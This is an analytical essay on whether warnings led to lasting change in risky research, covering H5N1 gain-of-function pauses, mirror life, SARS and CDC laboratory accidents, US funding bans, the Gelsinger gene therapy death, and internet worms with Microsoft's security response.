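H5N1 bird flu rarely spreads between people, but by one estimate it killed about 60 percent of those known to have caught it. In 2011 two NIH-funded groups, Ron Fouchier's in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin, produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Experiments like these, which give a pathogen new or stronger properties, are called gain-of-function research.

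The strongest warning came from outside the two laboratories. In December 2011 the biosecurity board recommended that journals leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. On January 20, 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause. They would stop making H5N1 viruses that spread more easily among mammals and stop experimenting with the ones they had. They continued to study natural strains.

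The 60-day pause lasted a year. During that time the board reviewed revised versions of both papers and changed its mind, by 12 votes to 6 in Fouchier's case. Both papers had appeared in full by June 2012. In January 2013 the researchers declared the pause over in countries that had settled their rules. Those with American funding had to wait another month, until the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a review framework. The framework required the department to weigh the benefits and dangers of any proposal expected to produce H5N1 that spreads among mammals through respiratory droplets before deciding whether to fund it.

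The pause did not affect the results that had caused the alarm, because the viruses already existed and the papers were in print seven months before the pause ended. The researchers' letter called the work important and presented the pause partly as time to explain its benefits, without conceding that the work was too dangerous. But they kept up the voluntary pause for six times as long as they had promised, which delayed their own projects.

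A year of discussion did not settle whether the experiments were worth the risk, and the Congressional Research Service describes arguments on both sides. Supporters say that knowing which mutations matter helps scientists choose vaccines before a pandemic starts. Opponents reply that an accident or theft could cause a pandemic, and that safer methods, such as work on universal vaccines, could bring similar benefits. Some researchers doubt that a formal comparison of risks and benefits could settle the question, partly because no single body collects reports of laboratory accidents.

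The pause was restraint, but it was too short to count as a course correction. The framework was a process change, though at first it resembled a specific fix because it covered only one virus. The department had to extend it to a second strain, H7N9, in August 2013, and a framework covering more pathogens replaced it in 2017, after a wider federal funding pause that began in 2014. Review before funding outlasted the dispute that produced it, so it counts as a course correction, but the researchers deserve little of the credit because the funder imposed it.

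### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse them all. According to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), from the research organization RAND, no one has made one, but scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years.

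Immune systems recognize bacteria partly by the handedness of their molecules, and so do the viruses and microbes that prey on them. A mirror bacterium might escape them all. If it could also find enough food, it might spread like an invasive species and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants.

Chemists at Purdue University warned of this danger in 1992, after another team reported the first mirror-image protein, but Ornes found that synthetic biologists did not seriously consider it at the time. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects to the National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favorite. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute, recalls that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was present. The foundation later funded a team that aimed to design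 and build mirror cells. The grant was worth $3 million according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, or $4 million according to Ireland's *Danger in the mirror* (2026). Chinese and European funders backed related projects.

Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist from outside this group who studies the risks of biotechnology, got the warning taken seriously. He began looking into mirror life with money from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. In February 2022 he described his fears to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Neither Relman nor the ecologists and immunologists he consulted found one. Through late 2023 and early 2024 a growing group of experts tried to disprove the idea that mirror cells would be an existential threat. The group included Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant. She came to believe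 the danger was real and says she is embarrassed that she didn't raise it first.

In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 38 scientists in all, published *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*. They wrote that most of them had started out skeptical. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows them to be safe, that research with that goal not be permitted, and that funders refuse to support it. They also wanted steps to prevent anyone from producing a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They asked for no new limits on individual mirror molecules, which may lead to longer-lasting drugs, and wanted most work on ordinary synthetic cells to continue.

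Scientists and funders have since done much of what the warning asked. Ireland reports that researchers have scaled back or abandoned the earlier projects. Members of the campaign write in Think Global Health that, as far as they know, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria has halted. After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation has said it will not fund research leading to a mirror microbe, and Renaissance Philanthropy said much the same in November 2025. Britain's main public research funder took a smaller step, adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

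Formal rules are scarcer. A UNESCO committee recommended a global moratorium, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* calls for international "red lines." But in February 2026 Ireland saw no sign of a moratorium, which frustrated Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert who thinks a ban on deliberate attempts to create mirror life would be uncontroversial. In July BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* reported that no research group was known to be trying to create it.

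Most of the evidence that work has stopped comes from the scientists themselves, and nobody inspects laboratories to check. Some projects may have ended because their grants ran out. The best evidence that the warning had an effect is that scientists like Adamala publicly gave up a goal they had been paid to pursue. They have shown restraint, but after two years, with the press and the United Nations still paying attention, it is too early to call it a course correction.

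Some scientists doubt that mirror bacteria would be dangerous. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, says in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that they would compete poorly and not survive well. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, points out that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should still work. Researchers can test some of these claims on separate mirror molecules without building a bacterium, and Fady's organization, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, is offering grants for such experiments. If the skeptics are right, biologists could resume the work after a delay of a few years.

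### Was it easier to stop when there was less to lose?

| Case | What researchers stopped | For how long | What followed | Expected benefits of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Certain gene-splicing experiments | About 7 months for most | NIH Guidelines, in force since 1976 | Very large, in medicine and basic science |
| Mousepox | Nothing | Not applicable | Report in 2004; federal policy in 2012 | Pest control |
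| H5N1 | Making bird flu more transmissible | 1 year | Review before funding, from 2013 | Disputed; possibly better vaccines |
| Mirror life | Work aimed at mirror bacteria | Since about 2024 | Funders' refusals; no moratorium as of February 2026 | Few |

Biologists showed the most restraint with mirror life, where they had the least to lose. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) finds few foreseeable benefits beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition, since chemists could make the useful molecules in other ways. Nobody had a mirror bacterium, and no product depended on one.

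The recombinant DNA case suggests that expected benefits affect whether researchers stop more than past spending does. In 1974 the technique was new and had no industry behind it, so biologists had invested little in it, but most went back to work within months because they expected so much from it. The flu researchers had established programs and also thought their work could save lives. They stopped for a year but always meant to resume. The mousepox case fits less well because the pest-control project was modest and still nobody stopped, although the alarming experiment was over by the time anyone knew there was a problem.

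The four cases differ in too many ways to settle the question. The worst outcome people feared from mirror life was far worse than in the other cases, which alone could explain why restraint went further there.

The dispute over mirror ribosomes is a better test because both sides fear the same outcome. Ribosomes are the structures in cells that assemble proteins, and making a mirror version would be a major step toward a mirror bacterium. It might also be a good way to manufacture drugs. Adamala wants research to stop before that step. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, thinks mirror ribosomes are worth developing and far removed from a living organism. Biologists largely agree on giving up mirror bacteria, which few of them need, but they have not reached the same agreement about ribosomes because some of them want to use them.

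Sebastian Oehm, who signed the 2024 warning and cofounded a company that works on mirror proteins, would set the limit well short of a mirror bacterium, so that a small violation would do less damage. He told BBC Science Focus that research is already eroding some of the possible limits. Ellington objects that the alarm came too far ahead of any threat. Stopping is easiest before careers and companies depend on the work, but the evidence of danger is also weakest then.

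## Did laboratory accidents and a patient's death change biological research?

The virus that causes severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) killed more than 770 people before it stopped spreading in July 2003. Over the next ten months it infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing, and in Beijing it spread to people outside the laboratory. The biologists who paused work on recombinant DNA and bird flu argued about what an escape might do, but the SARS virus had actually escaped, which left less to argue about.

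### Three SARS escapes

In late August 2003, a graduate student in Singapore fell ill with SARS. He studied West Nile virus, but the government laboratory where he did some of his experiments also grew SARS virus, which had contaminated his samples. An outside review panel found weak training and record-keeping at the laboratory, and Singapore closed it. Singapore's Biological Agents and Toxins Act, which requires laboratories to get approval before they keep dangerous pathogens, took effect in January 2006.

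That December a military scientist in Taipei caught SARS in a laboratory with the highest level of containment, probably while cleaning up a leak of liquid waste without full protection. He flew to a conference in Singapore, came home with a fever and waited several days before going to hospital. Nobody caught it from him. Taiwan closed the laboratory during the investigation.

The Beijing outbreak in the spring of 2004 was the worst of the three. Two researchers at China's National Institute of Virology fell ill, and one of them, a graduate student, started a chain of infections that reached seven more people, including her mother, who died. Investigators concluded that staff had treated the virus with a chemical meant to kill it and then moved it from a high-containment laboratory to an ordinary one without checking that the treatment had worked. The head of the Chinese Center for Disease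 Control and Prevention resigned. In November 2004, China adopted national rules requiring laboratories to get approval for work on the most dangerous microbes.

The accidents had different immediate causes (contaminated samples, a badly handled spill and virus that had not been fully inactivated), so fixing the fault in one laboratory would not have protected the next. The World Health Organization published stricter advice for SARS laboratories in the week that Taiwan confirmed its case, but the advice did not prevent the Beijing outbreak.

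Singapore's law and China's regulation have both lasted and count as course corrections. However, the SARS epidemic had badly frightened both governments before any laboratory infection, and they might have tightened their rules anyway. The accidents probably influenced when the governments acted, and how much attention they paid to laboratories, more than whether they acted.

### How often does this happen?

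Nobody knows how many people catch diseases in laboratories. In 2024 Stuart Blacksell and colleagues published a review in *The Lancet Microbe* of laboratory infections reported in journals and the news between 2000 and 2021. They found 309 infected people and eight deaths, involving 51 pathogens, along with 16 cases in which a pathogen escaped from a laboratory.

Half of the infections were with one type of *Salmonella*, a common cause of food poisoning. American health officials had traced large clusters of these cases to teaching and clinical laboratories, partly because some patients had a distinctive strain that suppliers sell for laboratory use. If a technician catches an ordinary local strain at work, the case is hard to distinguish from food poisoning caught elsewhere. The review's total is therefore a minimum, and it probably overrepresents infections that are easy to trace.

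American reporting rules also leave large gaps. NIH requires institutions to report significant accidents and illnesses within 30 days, but only in research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, according to NIH's comparison of old and proposed rules (2026). The requirement may not cover a researcher who catches a natural strain. Other agencies have their own rules for particular pathogens, and some incidents are reported only within the institution where they happened, according to the Congressional Research Service.

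NIH's draft biosafety policy would require reports of any confirmed or potential laboratory-acquired infection, and of every incident at the two highest containment levels. Until a requirement like this takes effect, nobody can say with much confidence whether a safety reform has reduced infections. A laboratory that starts reporting honestly may even look more dangerous than before.

### Live anthrax and forgotten smallpox

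In June 2014 a laboratory at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) made a mistake much like the one in Beijing. Staff treated anthrax bacteria with acid to kill them. When nothing had grown on a test plate after 24 hours, they sent the material to colleagues who worked without protection against live anthrax. About a week later, someone noticed anthrax growing on the plate. The incident may have exposed as many as 75 scientists, according to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. None became ill.

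A few weeks later, Food and Drug Administration (FDA) employees found old vials of smallpox in storage near Washington. Akst counts 16 vials, though CDC tests confirmed smallpox in only six. In July the CDC disclosed that one of its laboratories had contaminated a mild flu strain with deadly H5N1 and shipped it to poultry researchers, whose chickens died. Staff had known about the contamination for roughly six weeks before the agency's leaders heard.

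The CDC closed both laboratories, stopped sending material out of its high-containment facilities until it had reviewed their procedures, and created a senior post for laboratory safety. It had responded less strongly to an earlier warning in 2006, when the same anthrax laboratory shipped live anthrax to two outside laboratories, believing the material was harmless.

After the 2014 reforms, laboratories still mistook live pathogens for dead ones. That December a CDC technician may have handled live Ebola virus after colleagues sent the wrong samples. In 2015 the US Army discovered that one of its facilities had been shipping live anthrax to other laboratories for years, believing the bacteria were dead.

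The White House had meanwhile ordered two expert groups to review the country's biosafety and biosecurity system, according to Wolinetz's (2024) Senate testimony. In early 2017, almost three years after the anthrax accident, new federal regulations required laboratories to show that their methods for killing the most dangerous pathogens work. This rule addressed the fault behind the accident.

### The 2014 funding pause

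The best-known response to the 2014 accidents addressed a different danger. On October 17, 2014, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS (Middle East respiratory syndrome) viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Researchers could still study natural strains. The U.S. Government (2014) attributed the pause to that year's accidents at federal laboratories.

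None of those accidents involved a gain-of-function experiment, and the Congressional Research Service calls them unrelated to the dispute over the H5N1 experiments. But supporters of the experiments had argued that good containment made the risk acceptable, and that argument was weaker once the CDC had lost track of live anthrax. In July 2014 a group of critics that included the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch cited the accidents in a public call to curtail such work.

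The timing also suggests that the accidents had an effect. In September 2014, the government released new rules on dual-use research that left out gain-of-function work, but a month later it paused funding for the most controversial of those experiments. The dispute over bird flu had already identified which research to restrict, and the accidents probably explain why the government acted that autumn.

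Sources differ on how many projects the pause affected. NIH sent 18 letters to 14 institutions at the start, and Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist and prominent critic of the research, later used that figure in testimony. But 18 was an initial estimate of the projects that might qualify. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* reports that NIH's director, Francis Collins, said in 2017 that the pause had affected 21 projects and that 10 of them later received exceptions. If so, 11 remained subject to the pause throughout.

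The terms were also fairly loose. Work under federal contracts had to stop, but scientists with existing grants only had to consider pausing. An agency head could exempt research judged urgently necessary for public health or national security.

The government planned to spend 12 months reviewing the risks and benefits, but the pause lasted 38 months, until December 19, 2017. That day, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a framework for deciding whether to fund research that could create enhanced pandemic pathogens. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported that experts who had taken part in the discussions welcomed the framework, though some said important questions remained, such as how to publish the results responsibly.

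### Four reviews in seven years

A special panel at HHS reviewed proposals referred by the agencies that wanted to fund them. It reviewed four projects while the framework was active, according to HHS's *Research Reviews*.

Two of the four proposals were bird flu projects that had passed scientific review in 2013 and were then subject to the pause. The panel found no equally effective alternative that posed less risk, asked for changes, and approved both projects. NIH released the money in 2019. The other two proposals arrived in 2019 and 2024, and the panel rejected the dangerous parts of both. NIH funded the rest of the 2019 project but none of the 2024 one.

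The panel was therefore willing to refuse dangerous work, but it is less clear whether it saw enough of that work. HHS was the only department to set up such a process. The Congressional Research Service also describes a long dispute over a project that never reached the panel. Researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China had used NIH money to insert spike proteins from other coronaviruses into a bat virus. Spike proteins help a virus enter cells. Some critics say that both the pause and the framework should have covered this work. NIH concluded that neither did, and others agreed because the original virus could already infect human cells.

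A total of four could mean that scientists rarely proposed such experiments, that they gave up proposing them, or that funding agencies failed to refer them. To tell these apart, someone would need to examine a sample of the proposals NIH did not refer.

### From COVID-19 to a funding ban

In May 2024 the Biden administration announced broader rules in response to the COVID-19 pandemic and concern about the American-funded work in Wuhan, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus but objected that the public would learn little about the research under review. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the New York Times that Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University who has often warned against impeding useful research, also liked much of it.

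Institutions had a year to prepare for the rules, which were due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed an executive order telling the White House science office to revise or replace them within 120 days. NIH dropped its plans for the 2024 policy on May 7, and for a time it was unclear whether the older rules applied instead, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) noted.

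The executive order also suspended work already under way. NIH said in a June 2025 notice, quoted by the University of Maine, that it would terminate support for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern" or where oversight was inadequate, and suspend it elsewhere. NIH then suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in Science.

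The replacement policy was more than ten months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) carries the date July 20, 2026, and came out eight days later. It bans federal funding for research that could have "significant negative societal consequences" and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

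- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms
- weakening immunity or a vaccine
- helping the agent resist treatment or avoid detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

Earlier policies relied largely on lists of pathogens. This policy applies to any biological agent, so more depends on judgments about harm. For example, virologists routinely adapt viruses to infect mice so that they can test vaccines. That changes which hosts the virus can infect, but the ban applies only if the result could also cause serious harm to society.

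If a project might produce one of the seven outcomes, a single independent body must review it before an agency can fund it. Scientists who fail to recognize and report unexpected results can lose their federal funding for up to five years. The rules would cover a federally funded repeat of the mousepox experiment, which the 2012 policy would not.

### The case for the ban and the objections

The government argues that some experiments have risks that their benefits plainly do not justify. Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, adds that funding agencies should no longer assess their own work, 虎嗅网 reports. The 2017 framework gives his argument some support, because under it the agencies that wanted to fund research also decided whether to send it for review. The new body can audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declare that the rules do not apply to them. These audits would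 help show whether the earlier total of four was too low.

The American Society for Microbiology objects that the banned categories are broad enough to hinder research on infectious disease. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Most of the accidents described above involved poor handling of natural pathogens, which supports his view. But training only makes an escape less likely, while a ban can prevent the creation of the pathogens whose escape would do the most damage.

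The policy's vague wording worries people on both sides of the debate over tighter controls. Lipsitch, who has long wanted them, thinks agencies could carry out the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive," according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gronvall believes the government intends to discourage infectious disease research in general. She also points out that scientists run experiments because they don't know the results, so they can't always predict which ones will become dangerous.

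The 40 suspended projects are the best evidence so far that the rules cover too much research. The suspensions included work on tuberculosis, which is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it. 虎嗅网 reports that other suspended projects studied antibodies against deadly viruses without using the viruses themselves. However, these suspensions came under the 2025 order, and the new review body might allow many of the projects to resume.

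By late November 2026 the new system did not appear to be operating. The policy allowed 90 days to set up the review body and 120 for the agencies to issue guidance, though another passage allows 180 days for guidance. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still listed the policy under future changes and described the flagged projects as paused. HHS has said that a federally funded research center will run the review body, with details to follow. For now the 2025 suspension is the main restriction, and NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says it will be lifted once the guidance and the reviewers are in place.

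### Did the accidents drive these policies?

The accidents' influence is clearest in 2014 and fades after that. The pause set up the review that produced the 2017 framework, so the accidents contributed to the framework indirectly. By 2024, the main concern was COVID-19.

The pandemic is an unusual warning because people still disagree about how it began. In December 2024 the Republican majority on a House subcommittee concluded that the virus had probably come from a laboratory or research accident. The Democratic minority said that the subcommittee had not identified the origin, and that both a natural source and an accident remained plausible. In 2023 AI Impacts found that the laboratory hypothesis had not led to significant policy change, but the suspicion has since changed policy, even without proof.

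Party politics explains some of the difference between the 2024 rules and the 2026 ban, but not all of the move toward tighter control. A Democratic administration wrote the 2024 rules. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) reported that a bill to take decisions about gain-of-function funding away from NIH passed a Senate committee that same year with support from both parties. The change of president seems to have mainly affected the form of the restrictions, including the immediate suspension and the limits on work with China.

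Throughout, the government restrained scientists by controlling their funding, so its policies are only weak evidence that the accidents convinced researchers themselves that gain-of-function work was too dangerous. The government encourages but does not require institutions that take no federal life-science money to follow the 2026 policy, and it acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop all gain-of-function research.

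### Jesse Gelsinger and gene therapy

Gene therapy, which treats disease by putting genetic material into a patient's cells, had a much more direct warning. Jesse Gelsinger, who was 18, had a mild form of an inherited disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood, and he controlled it with drugs and a strict diet. In September 1999 he volunteered for a University of Pennsylvania trial testing the safety of a treatment intended for babies with the fatal form. Doctors infused a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of the gene into an artery leading to his liver. He had a severe immune reaction and died on September 17, four days after the infusion.

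FDA inspectors found that several earlier volunteers in the trial had suffered liver reactions serious enough that the researchers should have stopped and consulted the agency. The researchers had also left out of the consent form that monkeys had died after high doses of a similar virus. Both the university and the trial's leader, James Wilson, had a financial interest in a company that stood to benefit.

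Poor reporting extended beyond Pennsylvania. After the death, NIH asked other researchers using the same type of virus for their records and learned of 691 serious adverse events. NIH rules required researchers to report such events promptly, but they had done so for only 39. Many of the patients were already very ill, and the treatment probably did not cause most of the events. Some researchers had reported to the FDA and thought that was sufficient. But NIH could not have spotted a pattern across trials when it was missing 94 percent of the reports.

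In the weeks after the death, the FDA had the drug company Schering-Plough halt two trials of a similar treatment, and in January 2000 it stopped all gene therapy trials at Wilson's institute. That May the university decided the institute would no longer run human trials. Gelsinger's family sued, and the university settled. In a later settlement with the Justice Department, Wilson accepted restrictions on his clinical research that lasted until 2010.

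In March 2000, six months after the death, the FDA and NIH announced that sponsors of gene therapy trials would have to submit plans for monitoring patient safety. The agencies also began holding regular meetings where researchers could compare safety results. NIH revised its reporting requirements in November 2001 to match the FDA's more closely. NIH has since handed much of this oversight to the FDA, which still requires sponsors to report serious reactions, so the tighter monitoring counts as a course correction.

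NIH already had a reporting rule, so much of the improvement came from enforcing it. The near misses had not been enough to make researchers follow even that existing rule, and it took a death, an FDA investigation and a lawsuit before they did.

It is harder to say how much Gelsinger's death slowed the field, because gene therapy had other problems. In 1995 an expert panel for NIH had already complained that researchers were overselling weak results. A second shock came in 2002, when children in a French trial began to develop leukemia. In that trial and a similar one in London, five of 20 children eventually developed it, and one died. Writers on gene therapy often blame Gelsinger's death for a lost decade, but the field would probably have had a difficult period anyway, though perhaps a shorter one.

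The recovery depended partly on safer designs. Many researchers switched from the type of virus used on Gelsinger to adeno-associated virus, or AAV, which usually provokes a weaker immune reaction. Wilson's laboratory discovered several useful varieties of AAV. In December 2017 the FDA approved an AAV treatment for an inherited form of blindness, and in 2019 it approved another for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease that can kill infants.

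AAV is also dangerous at high doses. In 2018 Wilson's group reported severe toxicity in monkeys and piglets. Developers continued with high-dose treatments for muscle diseases, and several patients died. In 2025, after two boys died of liver failure, the company Sarepta temporarily stopped shipping its treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy at the FDA's request. The monitoring that followed Gelsinger's death helped regulators respond to such cases, but companies still accepted a known risk for patients with few alternatives.

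### How long the corrections took

| Warning | Main change | Kind of response | Response lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gelsinger's death, 1999 | Monitoring plans for gene therapy trials | Course correction | 6 months |
| Singapore SARS infection, 2003 | Law on dangerous pathogens | Course correction | 28 months |
| Taipei SARS infection, 2003 | Temporary closure of the laboratory | Brief restraint | Days |
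| Beijing SARS outbreak, 2004 | National rules for laboratories | Course correction | 7 months |
| CDC anthrax accident, 2014 | Rules on proving that pathogens are dead | Course correction | Almost 3 years |
| US laboratory accidents, 2014 | Gain-of-function funding pause | Restraint, for 38 months | 4 months |
| COVID-19, from early 2020 (origin disputed) | Funding suspension in 2025; ban announced in 2026 | Restraint, too recent to judge | More than 5 years |

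Agencies imposed temporary halts quickly, because they can close a laboratory or withhold money with a single decision. Lasting rules generally took longer. The two fastest followed the accidents that killed Gelsinger and the Beijing student's mother, where investigators could trace each death to a particular institution. The anthrax mistake killed nobody, and laboratories kept confusing live pathogens with dead ones while officials worked on a rule to prevent it.

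## Did internet worms change how software is written and patched?

A software company can't recall a flawed program as easily as an agency can close a laboratory the day after an accident, because the copies already run on other people's computers. Each owner has to install the repair, called a patch. Since 1988, internet worms have repeatedly exposed dangerous flaws written by programmers and left unpatched by owners.

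A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network without anyone's help. A computer virus attaches itself to another program and runs only when that program does. Worms can be useful, and researchers at Xerox wrote some in the late 1970s to spread work across idle machines. In 1982 two of the researchers, John Shoch and Jon Hupp, described how one worm had malfunctioned overnight and crashed about 100 computers in their building. They stopped every copy with a command they had built in.

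### The Morris worm

On November 2, 1988, a Cornell graduate student named Robert T. Morris released a worm on the internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers, mostly at universities and government laboratories. The worm guessed passwords and exploited flaws in two common programs. It deleted nothing, but it infected the same machines repeatedly until they slowed to a halt. According to GAO (1989), the investigative office of the US Congress, experts thought that a slightly altered version could have erased files, or changed them unnoticed for weeks.

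Accounts of the worm often say it infected 6,000 machines. That figure apparently came from an estimate that the worm had reached 10 percent of MIT's computers, which somebody then applied to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly put the total at 1,000 to 3,000.

The people fighting the worm relied on the network it was clogging. Spafford recounts in *A Failure to Learn from the Past* that at 3:34 the next morning, Andy Sudduth of Harvard, whom Morris had phoned, posted instructions for stopping the worm. The message took more than 24 hours to get through.

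Programmers at Berkeley, which distributed the affected version of the Unix operating system, posted patches for both flaws within two days. Several commercial vendors still had no patches after a month. DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to future attacks. GAO dates CERT's creation to mid-November, but Spafford says DARPA acted only after another break-in on November 29.

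CERT has lasted, so it counts as a course correction. However, it began with five staff, about 100 specialists on call, and no authority to make anyone write or install a patch. When GAO presented its findings in 1989, an official said that security had improved since the attack, but the Los Angeles Times headline was "Computer Network Seen as Still Vulnerable to Viruses."

Programmers changed much less. One of the two flaws was a buffer overflow, in which a program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for incoming data and doesn't check whether the data fit. The excess overwrites neighboring memory and can change what the program does next. The flaw came from "gets," a standard function in the C programming language that reads a line of text of any length. Experienced programmers knew it was dangerous, but the C standard adopted in 1989, a year after the worm, still included it, and the standards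 committee didn't remove it until 2011. Spafford wrote in 2003 that people had created and discovered hundreds of buffer overflows in the previous 15 years.

### Microsoft stops work on Windows

In July 2001 a worm called Code Red used a buffer overflow in Microsoft's web server software to infect more than 359,000 computers in a day. It defaced web pages and tried to overload the White House website. Nimda followed in September and spread by several routes, including email. Microsoft had already published patches for the main flaws each worm used.

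Microsoft began to risk losing customers. Gartner, which advises large companies on technology, recommended that any business hit by both worms immediately look into replacing Microsoft's web server. Apache, a free rival, already ran more websites. Software licenses generally protect makers from lawsuits over flaws, so Microsoft probably worried more about losing customers than about losing lawsuits.

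On January 15, 2002, Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, sent all employees a memo on what he called Trustworthy Computing, telling them to put security ahead of new features whenever the two conflicted. The next month Microsoft halted development of Windows so that about 8,500 people could take security training and search existing code for flaws. The work took two months instead of the planned one and cost an estimated $100 million.

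The halt was an unusually expensive form of restraint, since it delayed the product Microsoft depended on most. Microsoft already had a small security team called the Secure Windows Initiative before Code Red appeared, and the attacks of September 11, 2001, had made its customers more anxious about security. It might have expanded its security work anyway, but it seems unlikely to have stopped work on Windows without the worms and its customers' reaction to them.

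### Slammer and the limits of a fast response

A year after Gates's memo, on January 25, 2003, a worm called Slammer attacked Microsoft's database software, SQL Server. It was only 376 bytes long, about three or four sentences of text. Moore, Paxson and colleagues explain in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that its small size made it fast. Code Red had to wait for a reply from each computer it contacted, but Slammer fit in a single packet of data and could send copies to random addresses without waiting.

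Early in the outbreak, each infected machine tried about 4,000 addresses per second. The internet had about 4.3 billion possible addresses, of which at least 75,000 belonged to vulnerable machines. So each infected machine would find new victims at a rate of:

4,000 × 75,000 / 4.3 billion = 0.07 per second

At that rate the number of infections doubles about every 10 seconds (0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 0.07). Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) report a measured doubling time of 8.5 seconds in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*. The calculation would also give 8.5 seconds if about 88,000 machines were vulnerable, which is plausible because the researchers regard 75,000 as a minimum.

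Starting from one machine, 16 doublings give 65,536 infections, so reaching 75,000 takes slightly more than 16:

16.2 doublings × 8.5 seconds = 138 seconds

If nothing had slowed it, Slammer would have reached all 75,000 machines in under two and a half minutes. Code Red, which doubled every 37 minutes, would have taken about ten hours to reach as many.

The real outbreak was slower, but it still reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. The slide presentation *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* shows that growth followed the simple pattern for only about the first 40 seconds. After that, the worm's own traffic jammed the connections it used to spread. Random guessing also finds fewer new targets as more machines are infected.

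Many network administrators blocked Slammer's traffic within an hour, which was quick given that it was a Saturday and the middle of the night in the United States. By then the worm had infected almost every machine it could, so the blocking relieved the congestion but prevented almost no infections.

If the owners of half the vulnerable machines had installed the patch, they would have protected those machines but given everyone else only two more minutes. Each infected machine would have found victims half as often, so infections would have doubled every 17 seconds, and the worm would have reached the remaining 37,500 machines in about 15.2 doublings, or 258 seconds. Any defense had to be in place before the worm appeared or work without human action.

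Microsoft had released the patch on July 24, 2002, six months before Slammer spread. Many owners of vulnerable machines did not know they needed it, because other companies' products included a version of SQL Server. Some machines went unpatched for other reasons, since the worm also infected some of Microsoft's own servers. Slammer carried no instructions to damage anything, but the network congestion it caused led airlines to cancel flights, took down cash machines, and disrupted an emergency call center near Seattle.

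### Changing the defaults

Blaster, which struck home computers as well as offices in August 2003, contained a message telling Bill Gates to stop making money and fix his software. Microsoft later estimated that the worm had infected at least eight million computers. It had published a patch 26 days before the worm appeared. Thousands of people looking for flaws had missed this one, another buffer overflow, which was also present in Windows Server 2003, the first version of Windows that Microsoft released after the two-month halt.

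Windows XP already included a firewall, a program that blocks unwanted connections. It could have stopped Blaster, but Microsoft had shipped it switched off. In August 2004 the company released Service Pack 2, a free update to Windows XP that turned the firewall on and strongly encouraged owners to let Windows install patches automatically. Microsoft moved developers off the next version of Windows to finish the update. This change of course came 12 months after Blaster and 19 months after Slammer. It also made protection less dependent on how quickly people react, because a firewall that is already running blocks unwanted connections without anyone having to act.

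Also in 2004, about three years after Code Red, Microsoft began requiring a set of security practices called the Security Development Lifecycle for most of its products. Before release, developers have to work out how someone might attack a product, avoid a list of dangerous functions, and pass a security review. Microsoft still uses it, so it too counts as a course correction.

### Did the software get safer?

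In 2008, Jeff Jones, a security director at Microsoft, compared the number of vulnerabilities disclosed in two versions of Windows during their first year. Windows XP, released in 2001, had 119. Windows Vista, the first version for home computers developed entirely under the new rules, had 66, or 45 percent fewer. Microsoft had an interest in the result, and fewer people used Vista, which may have made it a less attractive target. But many more researchers were looking for flaws by 2007.

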